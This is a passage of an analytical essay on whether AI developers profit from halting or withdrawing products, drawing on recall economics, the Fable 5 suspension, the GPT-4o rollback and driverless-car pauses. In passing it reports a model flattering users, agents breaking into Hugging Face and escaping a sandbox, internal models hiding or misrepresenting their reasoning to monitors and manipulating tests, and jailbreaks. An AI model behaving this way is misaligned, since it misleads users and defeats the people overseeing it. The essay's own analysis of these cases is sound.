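All these figures come from one analyst and one service, whose customers can change models more easily than almost anyone else. The figures also end on 29 June, two days before Fable 5 came back.

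### What the suspension cost Anthropic

Better evidence comes from Ramp, a corporate card and expense company that publishes the share of its American business customers that pay each AI developer. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that Anthropic's share rose 1.4 points to 42.4% in June, the month of the suspension, while OpenAI's fell 0.1 points to 39.5%. Anthropic's share then reached 43.5% in July and 43.8% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

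These figures would not show it if a business kept its Anthropic account but moved half its work elsewhere. But such switching was still rare. In June, 5.8% of the businesses that spent money on AI used platforms like OpenRouter, and 93% of those also paid Anthropic.

Anthropic's revenue also kept growing. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) cites the company's share-offering documents, which show revenue of $11.6 billion in the June quarter, which contained the whole suspension, and $17.0 billion in the September quarter. Anthropic also publishes a run rate, which is 13 times the last 28 days of usage fees plus a year's worth of current subscriptions.

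| Date, 2026 | Anthropic's run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | $47 billion | Futurum Group |
| July | over $65 billion | Weiss Ratings |
| End of September | about $71 billion | Ehsan |
| End of October | about $81 billion | Ehsan |

The first two figures come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* and Weiss Ratings' investor article *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*.

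A rough upper estimate of the lost sales is about $260 million, a little over 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the June quarter. Anthropic was earning about $127 million a day that quarter, and in the month after its return, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of what businesses in a Ramp sample spent on Anthropic's models. The estimate assumes that Fable 5 would have brought in the same share of revenue for 18 days, and that none of that money went to Anthropic's other models. The true figure is probably lower, because customers who needed a Claude model could still use Opus 4.8. Demand might have been unusually high in the first weeks after the launch, which would raise the figure, but Ramp's sample leans towards technology firms and so probably overstates Fable 5's share.

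Fable 5 did less well than expected after its return. It made up 6% of the tokens that businesses in the sample bought from Anthropic that month, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, made up 25% of OpenAI's. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed this to price, since Fable 5 cost twice as much. The suspension may have made matters worse by using up weeks in which Fable 5 had no close rival. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, and Willison quotes a news report that OpenAI's annualised revenue then rose 35% in under a quarter, to more than $40 billion. OpenAI had also delayed GPT-5.6's general release at the government's request.

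Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called 45% in three months "not good growth" by the company's own standards, and blamed unpopular versions of Opus, customers' worries about how long Anthropic keeps Fable 5's data, a strong new model from OpenAI, and perhaps the summer lull. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) also cites about $600 million in revenue reductions from new prices and discounts. Neither lists the suspension as a cause. Anthropic's run rate rose by 14% in October, when total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by 1.65%, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

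Anthropic had not yet listed its shares on a stock exchange in June, but traders could bet on their value through a contract. Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* reported that the contract fell 3.7% after the order. The same percentage fall in the company's recent $965 billion valuation would be a loss of about $36 billion, more than a hundred times the estimate of lost sales. Johnson & Johnson's market value fell by 26 times the cost of its recall. The comparison is weak, though, because traders had only $8.6 million in open positions in the Anthropic contract, so a few of them could have moved the price.

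FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared its forecasts before and after the order. Its middle estimate of Anthropic's value once listed rose slightly, from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, for unrelated reasons. The low end of its range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order. FutureSearch expected some of the damage to last because investors now knew that the government could switch off the company's best product. Anthropic priced its share offering on 18 November, four weeks before the forecast's central date.

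French President Emmanuel Macron suggested at a G7 summit that Europeans would not buy American models if Washington might "flip the switch", according to a newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026). Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" from such government orders, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

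Sympathy for Anthropic was brief. *Quantitative Analysis* tracked comments on Hacker News and Reddit and found that anger at the government peaked on 12 June, the day of the order. By 2 July, complaints about Anthropic had overtaken it. Users objected mainly to the usage cap and the upcoming charges, and some called the return a bait and switch. This fits Coombs's theory of blame, since the government issued the order but Anthropic set the new terms.

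Anthropic was growing fast, and 18 days without its flagship product did it little harm. Anthropic did not choose the suspension, so we can't infer from it whether customers reward a developer for restraint.

### Halts that developers chose

OpenAI voluntarily rolled back GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. On 25 April it had finished releasing an update that made the model excessively flattering. Users posted conversations in which it praised ridiculous business plans and applauded someone for giving up their medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and told the public the next day.

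Within a week, the company published two explanations that were unusually frank about its mistakes. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Its trials had found that people liked the new version, and it had released it even though some expert testers thought the model's manner seemed slightly off.

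ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback, 700 million by August and 800 million by October. It had been growing just as quickly before, so the rollback did not visibly hurt or help its growth. Users lost an update that had been out for three or four days and that most of them had never asked for, and nothing else about the service changed.

Some customers liked what OpenAI was trying to remove. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so many users protested that it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. A number of them were grieving for what they described as a companion. Johnson & Johnson had faced no demand to bring back the old Tylenol bottle. Families have since sued OpenAI over suicides that they attribute partly to GPT-4o's agreeable manner, so the rollback did not end claims about the model.

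Google's pause lasted much longer. In February 2024, users of its chatbot, Gemini, found that it drew racially diverse groups when they asked for German soldiers of 1943 or America's founding fathers, and that it sometimes refused to draw white people. On 22 February, about three weeks after introducing the feature, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. A senior executive explained the next day that the company had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases where a range was plainly wrong. An executive said the feature would be back within weeks, but it did not return until 28 August, at first only for paying users.

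Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, did not fall on the day of the pause but dropped more than 4% the following Monday, cutting the company's value by roughly $80 billion. Over the weekend, critics had moved on to Gemini's written answers. An event study limited to the day of the announcement would have missed the loss, as it would have for Johnson & Johnson. Image-making earned Google almost nothing, so the size of the fall also suggests that investors were worried about more than pictures. They seem to have taken the episode as evidence that the company was losing to OpenAI.

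Investors changed their minds fairly soon. In late April 2024, strong results and a first dividend lifted Alphabet's value above $2 trillion. By October 2025 Gemini had about 650 million monthly users, many of whom had joined that summer to use a new image tool. The six-month pause on generating pictures of people had not kept them away, though most probably weren't using Gemini in February 2024 and may never have heard of the pause.

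Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters, permanently gave up part of its audience. Many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had killed himself after months of such conversations, sued the company, and other families later sued too. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. Two senators had introduced a bill to bar minors from AI companions the day before, so the company was acting under pressure, much like Burke in 1982.

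Character.AI's chief executive said that minors made up less than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users. They probably accounted for an even smaller share of revenue, since few teenagers pay for subscriptions. The company's limits on minors came more than a year after the first lawsuit and did not end the existing suits. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle several of them. It is hard to know whether parents or adult users thought better of Character.AI for acting, since the company is private and its user numbers depend as much on competition from other chatbots as on its reputation.

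### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars offer the clearest contrast between two halts, because Cruise and Waymo ran the same kind of service in the same city.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. Officials said the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles and had not told them about the dragging when it first described the crash. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service across the country.

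Cruise's nationwide halt went further than the state had ordered, but it came more than three weeks after the crash and after a regulator had accused the company of hiding the worst of it. Cruise then recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, lost its chief executive and laid off about a quarter of its staff. Some cars went back on the road in 2024 with safety drivers, but the company never resumed driverless service for the public. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding it after spending more than $10 billion.

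Riders had little to do with the outcome. The injured woman was not a customer, and regulators and the parent company together ended the business. That is roughly what the break-even model predicts for harm to outsiders, where the loss comes through authorities and courts. The halt itself probably hurt Cruise less than its other problems did. It was losing billions of dollars a year, and lawyers hired by General Motors to investigate blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators.

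Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and several times as many a year later. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions. It then chose to pause driverless freeway rides in other states too, its second nationwide pause of those rides that year.

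Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported a week later that the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo also published an analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Cruise had no record on that scale in 2023. Waymo's pause does not appear to have troubled Alphabet's investors. Ehsan, writing about Anthropic, recorded that Alphabet was up 2.85% in early-afternoon trading on the day of California's order. But Waymo is a small part of Alphabet, so the share price is weak evidence, and riders have had only a few weeks to react.

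### Holding back without a halt

A developer can also show restraint by limiting a product before it reaches the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could find and repair weaknesses in critical software. In doing so, Anthropic gave up sales of its most capable model to everyone else.

In April, Anthropic also overtook OpenAI for the first time on Ramp's measure, with 34.4% of businesses against 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). But Anthropic had long been catching up. VentureBeat noted that its number of business customers had quadrupled over the year, while OpenAI's had hardly grown. Futurum Group attributed Anthropic's revenue growth mainly to large companies and to Claude Code, its programming tool. The publicity around Mythos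 Preview may have helped, both by making Anthropic look careful and by advertising a model too powerful to sell, but the two effects can't be separated.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test, because the company accepted a visible loss for a stated principle. It refused to give the US military permission to use Claude for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court panel upheld the label in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

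The public at first responded enthusiastically. Claude topped Apple's American chart of free apps at the end of February, and many people deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. The evidence that businesses also responded favorably is suggestive at most. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* put Anthropic's share of businesses at 19.5% in January, up 2.8 points in a month. The April figures imply that its share reached 30.6% by March, a gain of about 5.5 points a month during the dispute, roughly twice the January pace.

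Few of those gains came from OpenAI, whose share fell by less than a percentage point between January and March. If businesses had been rewarding Anthropic's principles, more might have dropped the rival that took the Pentagon's work, although a business can easily pay for both. Anthropic also released new models and tools in those months, and its growth had begun before the dispute. At most, the figures rule out a heavy commercial penalty among ordinary businesses. Anthropic still warned in its offering documents that the label could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or ask for extra contract protections.

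Ending access for some customers may cost more than any of this. EconoTimes reported in November that customers Anthropic had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms generated 5 to 7% of its revenue. That is at least twice the share of a quarter's revenue that the Fable 5 suspension could have cost, and Anthropic said tighter enforcement might slow its growth.

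## Whether the conditions hold for an AI developer

No AI developer has yet done what Johnson & Johnson did in October 1982, when it chose to withdraw a leading product across the country because the product might kill people. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 because of a government order, OpenAI swapped one version of GPT-4o for another within days, and Cruise stopped its cars nationwide only after California had suspended its permits. Whether a halt like Burke's recall would pay therefore has to be worked out from the older cases. They suggest seven conditions under which a withdrawal tends to help the firm:

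- The public already knows about the danger.
- People do not blame the firm for it.
- The firm chooses the withdrawal itself and pays a real price for it.
- Customers can see the repair.
- Customers can wait for the product, or use another of the firm's products until it returns.
- The firm can afford the gap in its sales.
- Its rivals soon have to follow the same rule.

Tylenol met nearly all of these conditions. A firm can do well without some of them, as Maple Leaf did after its own plant caused 22 deaths, but each one makes a withdrawal more attractive in the break-even model. If the public knows about the danger, the firm keeps less of its business by continuing to sell the product. A visible repair, a substitute and a rule that binds rivals help it keep more of its business after a withdrawal.

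### Three occasions for a halt

A developer might halt a system after visible harm, when the news has linked an injury to the system. It might halt one after a near miss, when the system has done something dangerous without badly hurting anyone, as Waymo's cars did when they drove into a construction closure. Or it might halt one because of its own test results, while nobody outside the company suspects a problem.

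AI developers have so far halted systems in public use only after outsiders noticed a problem. They have acted with less prompting only on systems that customers were not yet using. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for caution. AI agents that the company was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

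In November, Anthropic went further and acted without an incident to prompt it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. He described the delay as proactive, to give the company time to improve the model's security and behaviour (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

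None of these pauses took anything away from customers. Halting a system in use interrupts people's work, so it tests their loyalty in a way that a delay cannot. Four of the seven conditions also depend on what prompted the halt:

| Condition | After visible harm | After a near miss | On test results alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public knows about the danger | Yes | Only if it made the news | No |
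| People do not blame the firm | Seldom true | Seldom true | Nobody is looking for a culprit yet |
| The firm chooses the halt and pays for it | Usually under pressure | More freely | Freely |
| Customers can see the repair | Partly, through outside testers | Partly, through outside testers | Hardly, since they never saw the fault |

### Who would get the blame

The closest AI equivalent of the Tylenol poisoner is someone who gets past a system's safeguards and uses it to do harm. But McNeil had not designed its capsules to withstand a poisoner, whereas AI developers advertise their safeguards, so people may blame them when the safeguards fail. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that it was probably impossible to make any AI model immune to *jailbreaks*, the techniques that bypass its safeguards. A warning like that makes a failure less surprising, but it also makes it harder for the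 developer to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

Other faults, such as the tendency of OpenAI's GPT-4o to flatter its users, come from the developer's own work. In Coombs's theory of blame, such a fault is an accident at best and preventable harm at worst.

AI developers have also spent years warning that their products could be dangerous, so some people think a halt proves the warnings right, while others treat it as a joke. After the Fable 5 order, a popular comment on Hacker News compared Anthropic to a "Doomsday Device Company" that advertises its device as the best and most powerful while arguing that such devices need regulation. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days*, the article that supplied the OpenRouter traffic counts, dates the fall in trust in Anthropic to around the time of the order. It also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said the industry's fearmongering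 had been "hoisted by its own petard".

A developer that halts a system because of internal tests avoids blame at first, but the announcement is how the public first learns of the danger. Customers will ask how long the company has known and what the system did in the meantime, and past users may raise the same questions in legal claims.

In Ben-Shahar's formula for recalls, the prospect of lawsuits distorts a firm's decision less when a, the ratio of past to future sales, is small. AI developers are growing fast, so their a is probably low, which should make them more willing to halt than an established drug company. If a is 0.2 and half of all victims could have won compensation even without a halt, the bracketed term in the formula is 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. The ideal is 0.5, so the distortion is modest.

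But harm from an AI system can be hard to trace, especially when it is bad advice or help with a crime. If only one victim in ten could have won without a halt, the bracket becomes 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.08, and the firm never halts, however dangerous the system is. This assumes that every victim wins after a halt, which is extreme because a plaintiff would still have to show that the system caused the injury.

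### Whether customers would see a real sacrifice

Anthropic's measures in November 2026 were cheap enough for a careless firm to copy. Besides the training delay, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) noted in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

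One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors reward a short delay, and the shares had dipped below their offering price the week before. But if investors do reward one, any developer could profit from announcing a delay, so doing so is weak evidence that the company is careful.

Sceptics make this point about safety talk in general. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and argued that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" that protects a leading firm from its competitors. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for limits on AI, Landymore sarcastically implied that Altman was in a position to act himself. A developer could answer both writers better by switching off a system that was earning money than by publishing another essay. Trent's argument would still have some force if the system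 came back a month later under rules the developer had helped to write.

OpenAI did take on one large and continuing cost after the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, which a careless rival would not want to accept. But customers can't see the monitoring, so OpenAI gains no trust from it.

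Voluntary halts have also become harder to tell from ordered ones. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that two weeks after the Fable 5 order, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and let officials approve access customer by customer. OpenAI complied. When officials make requests like this before a release, customers can't easily know whether a developer is holding back out of caution or because the government asked.

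### A repair inside the system

Anyone could see what the new Tylenol package was for. An AI developer repairs a system by retraining it or adding a filter, and customers notice mainly when the system refuses to do something it used to do. Fable 5's new classifier stops the technique that Amazon reported, but that is weak evidence that it would stop techniques nobody has reported yet.

Outside testers can partly fill the gap, as motoring journalists did for the Mercedes A-Class and a US government centre did for Fable 5. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score jailbreaks. The score would reflect how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone else could discover it. If developers published these scores before and after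 a repair, business buyers could compare them. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, and says that some have begun work at Anthropic.

These tests work well for a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but they are much less reliable if the fault is in what the system itself tends to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, concedes that AI systems may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing". *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. A developer in that position may not know whether its repair has worked, in which case it can hardly show customers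 that the system is fixed.

Withdrawing an AI system from customers may not remove the danger, either. Johnson & Johnson burned the capsules it took back, but an AI developer can keep running a withdrawn system internally. The models that broke into Hugging Face had never been on sale. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

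### Substitutes and the cost of a gap

Fable 5 users could fall back on Opus 4.8, much as Tylenol users could switch to tablets. An older version is a better stopgap than tablets were in 1982, because it takes no manufacturing and customers already know it. But it works only if the danger is limited to the newest version. If the fault came from training data or a method that the whole family of models shares, the developer would have no safe version to offer.

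In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out an early plan for restricting or withdrawing AI models after release. They recommended that developers keep control over access to their models, set up incident response teams in advance, and get customers to accept beforehand that access may change. They also described measures short of a shutdown, such as restricting certain users, limiting how often people can use the system, or removing a dangerous capability. A customer whose contract mentions the possibility of a halt is less likely to feel cheated by one. The plan does not cover models that anyone can download, because a developer can't recall those.

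How long a developer could survive without sales depends on what else it sells. Google is in Johnson & Johnson's position, since pausing one AI product would hardly affect its income. Anthropic is closer to what McNeil would have been without its parent company. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the September quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, so an 18-day halt of every Claude model, the length of the Fable 5 suspension, would cost about $3.3 billion. That is nearly 5% of a year's revenue at that rate, compared with under 2% of yearly sales for the Tylenol recall, and Anthropic would still have to pay for most of its computers during the halt. Halting only the newest model costs far less, as it did in the Fable 5 suspension.

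### The break-even probability for an AI system

The break-even model gives a rough idea of how these conditions add up. Keep the values used for Tylenol (V = 100, C = 10, k = 0.2 and L = 20), but suppose that r, the fraction of the business that survives a withdrawal, is 0.6 instead of 0.83, because customers can't see the repair and rivals' systems are easy to try:

q* = (10 + 40) / (80 + 20) = 50%

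The developer should halt only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance of an accident that people will trace to its system. For Tylenol, the threshold was 27%.

After visible harm to its own customers, the developer is sure that people will connect the harm with its system. Carrying on leaves it with 20 and halting leaves it with 60 − 10 = 50, so it should halt. After a near miss, it might put the chance of a traced accident at 30%. Carrying on is then worth 100 − 30 = 70 on average, which is 20 more than halting. If its only evidence is a worrying test result and it puts the chance at 5%, carrying on is worth 95 on average, which is 45 more than halting. On these numbers, halting is in the developer's commercial interest only after the first injury has happened.

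Both r and k are assumptions. If an accident harms outsiders, such as a company whose computers someone attacks with the system's help, most customers may stay. The next table shows how the answer changes if 70% of the business survives an accident instead of 20%.

| Fraction kept after a halt (r) | Break-even probability if k = 0.2 | Break-even probability if k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 70% | Never worth halting |
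| 0.60 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.83 | 27% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 30% |

The value of r could rise above 0.6 if customers can use an older model in the meantime, if the halt is short and has an announced end date, or if a credible outside test confirms the repair. A developer has no bottles to buy back, so C may be lower than 10 unless it has to pay refunds or compensation under its contracts. If C is zero, the break-even probability at r = 0.6 falls to 40%.

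Other factors would lower r. The repaired system may be worse than the original, as Fable 5 was for some programmers. A rival may launch a better model during the halt, and a developer can lose its lead in AI within weeks. A halt may also remind businesses that a system they depend on can become unavailable overnight, which would make them rely on it less even after it returned.

How easily customers can switch matters more than any of these, but easy switching lets customers return as well as leave. Suppose the product would have earned steady profits for 24 months, and 60% of its customers leave during a halt. If none of them returns, r is 0.4 and the break-even probability is 70%. If a tenth of those still away return each month, the developer loses the equivalent of five and a half months' profit, r is about 0.77, and the break-even probability drops to 33%. If half of those still away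 return each month, it loses only about 1.2 months' profit and the break-even probability is 15%. The same 60% left in each case, so the number of customers who leave during a halt is a poor guide to how much profit the developer will lose.

The Fable 5 suspension offers some evidence that AI customers come back quickly, or never completely leave. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted in *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days*, expected developers to send some of their work to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 while keeping their other suppliers, which he called "partial routing, not overnight replacement". The research firm Forrester thought Anthropic's direct losses were limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only 72 hours, too short a time for businesses to build much around it. This doesn't show what would happen a year after a launch. Customers who had built their products on a model would find it harder to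 leave but would suffer more from the interruption, and some would protect themselves against another one. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* already describes companies keeping a second supplier's model ready.

The model leaves out harm that the developer would not have to pay for. Suppose an accident would do damage worth 1,000, ten times the value of the product line, and the courts made the developer pay 20. Counting all of the damage, the same formula gives 50 / (80 + 1,000), or less than 5%. Trent quotes Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could within a year cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". No developer could pay for all of a disaster that size, so fear of liability can't make it as careful as the public would want. Counting what users lose during a halt would raise the 5% figure.

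### Who might reward a halt

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the best-known argument that responsible conduct benefits a company, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He adds that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead to make responsible choices.

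He is describing his own company's success, and he can observe hiring more easily than customers' loyalty. But the argument about staff is the strongest part of the case for a reward, because staff can check why a developer halted a system, while customers have to take its word. Anthropic shares its full reports on catastrophic risk with at least 200 employees, and a version with few omissions with nearly all the rest, so many of them would know whether a halt was a sacrifice or a publicity exercise. They also care which it was. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some think the companies should stop training new models altogether, and employees told her they fear that executives will choose profit over safety. A developer that halted a dangerous system at its own expense could expect to keep some researchers who might otherwise leave.

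Regulators can also check, at least in part, and they can do a firm more damage than customers can, as Cruise found. If a developer has a record of halting systems early and reporting why, regulators might call it about the next problem instead of issuing an order, though no AI case has yet tested this.

The general public is harder to win over because it starts out suspicious. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup and Bentley University found in 2025 that 31% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% two years earlier. In Dawar and Pillutla's experiment, a full recall did least for the firm that people expected little of, so low trust may reduce the reward for a developer that acts better than people expect. In another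 Gallup survey in 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. But people who support rules for every company may not pay more to a single company that follows such rules voluntarily.

Dave Karpf, who studies the technology industry's public statements, doubts that companies will restrain themselves for long. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom, and concludes that regulation has to change the incentives because a handful of companies are now racing for market share and investors' money. He also points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

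### What the developers have promised

Both leading developers have written down what they will do if their rivals are less careful, and neither promises to hold back alone.

Anthropic once came close to such a promise. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development if a model's abilities outran its safeguards (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

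The current version took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic argues in it that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore recommends safety measures for the whole industry that it won't commit itself to following alone. It makes firmer commitments for three situations:

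- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay until it can.
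- If a competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The list omits the situation that developers usually worry about, in which close rivals are careless. "Highly capable" also covers only models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that make AI progress dramatically faster. A model that was merely very good at hacking would not trigger the first two commitments. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing development or deployment in other cases. Its board and an independent trust must also approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous.

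Anthropic's reasoning is more persuasive about training than about halting a system in use. A developer that stops training falls behind and may lose the ability to study the most advanced systems. Withdrawing a finished system from customers mainly loses the developer revenue, since it can still use the system for research and restore access in minutes. The argument still applies if customers move to a rival's system that is just as dangerous, because the halt then protects nobody. Anthropic made a similar point about Fable 5 when it found that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report.

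Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the change of policy as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Ramp's figures show no such reaction among customers, as Anthropic's share of American businesses kept rising quickly through March and April. The company's dispute with the Pentagon was winning it admirers at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated. But a promise works as a hostage, in Klein and Leffler's sense, only if breaking it loses the firm a lot of money, and Anthropic does not seem to have lost much.

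OpenAI's position is based on a clause it added in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. Under it, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and it began rewriting the framework in August.

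By November, OpenAI was asking for limits on all AI developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had proposed that the industry agree on limits to AI development and measure progress by how well a model predicts text. A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should agree how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. Constantin pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get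 all the leading developers to agree.

### The law on slowing down together

If acting alone is too expensive, developers could act together. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. By that night, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already disagreed.

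Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now includes xAI. The subscribers alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

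American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. A joint halt of AI systems would face a similar objection. The hard part for the subscribers is proving an agreement, because the Court has also held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own. A signed pact between developers to switch off their models on the same day would prove one, though four executives praising the same essay may not.

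A developer can legally halt its own system, whatever its rivals do. Companies can also generally join in asking the government for a rule that binds them all, as the drug industry did in 1982 when it backed the FDA's packaging regulation. Anthropic has asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers". In November 2026, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators on what they may discuss. Clear guidance would let developers agree on how to test a repair or score a jailbreak without fear of a lawsuit, even if only a government could make them all stop selling at once.
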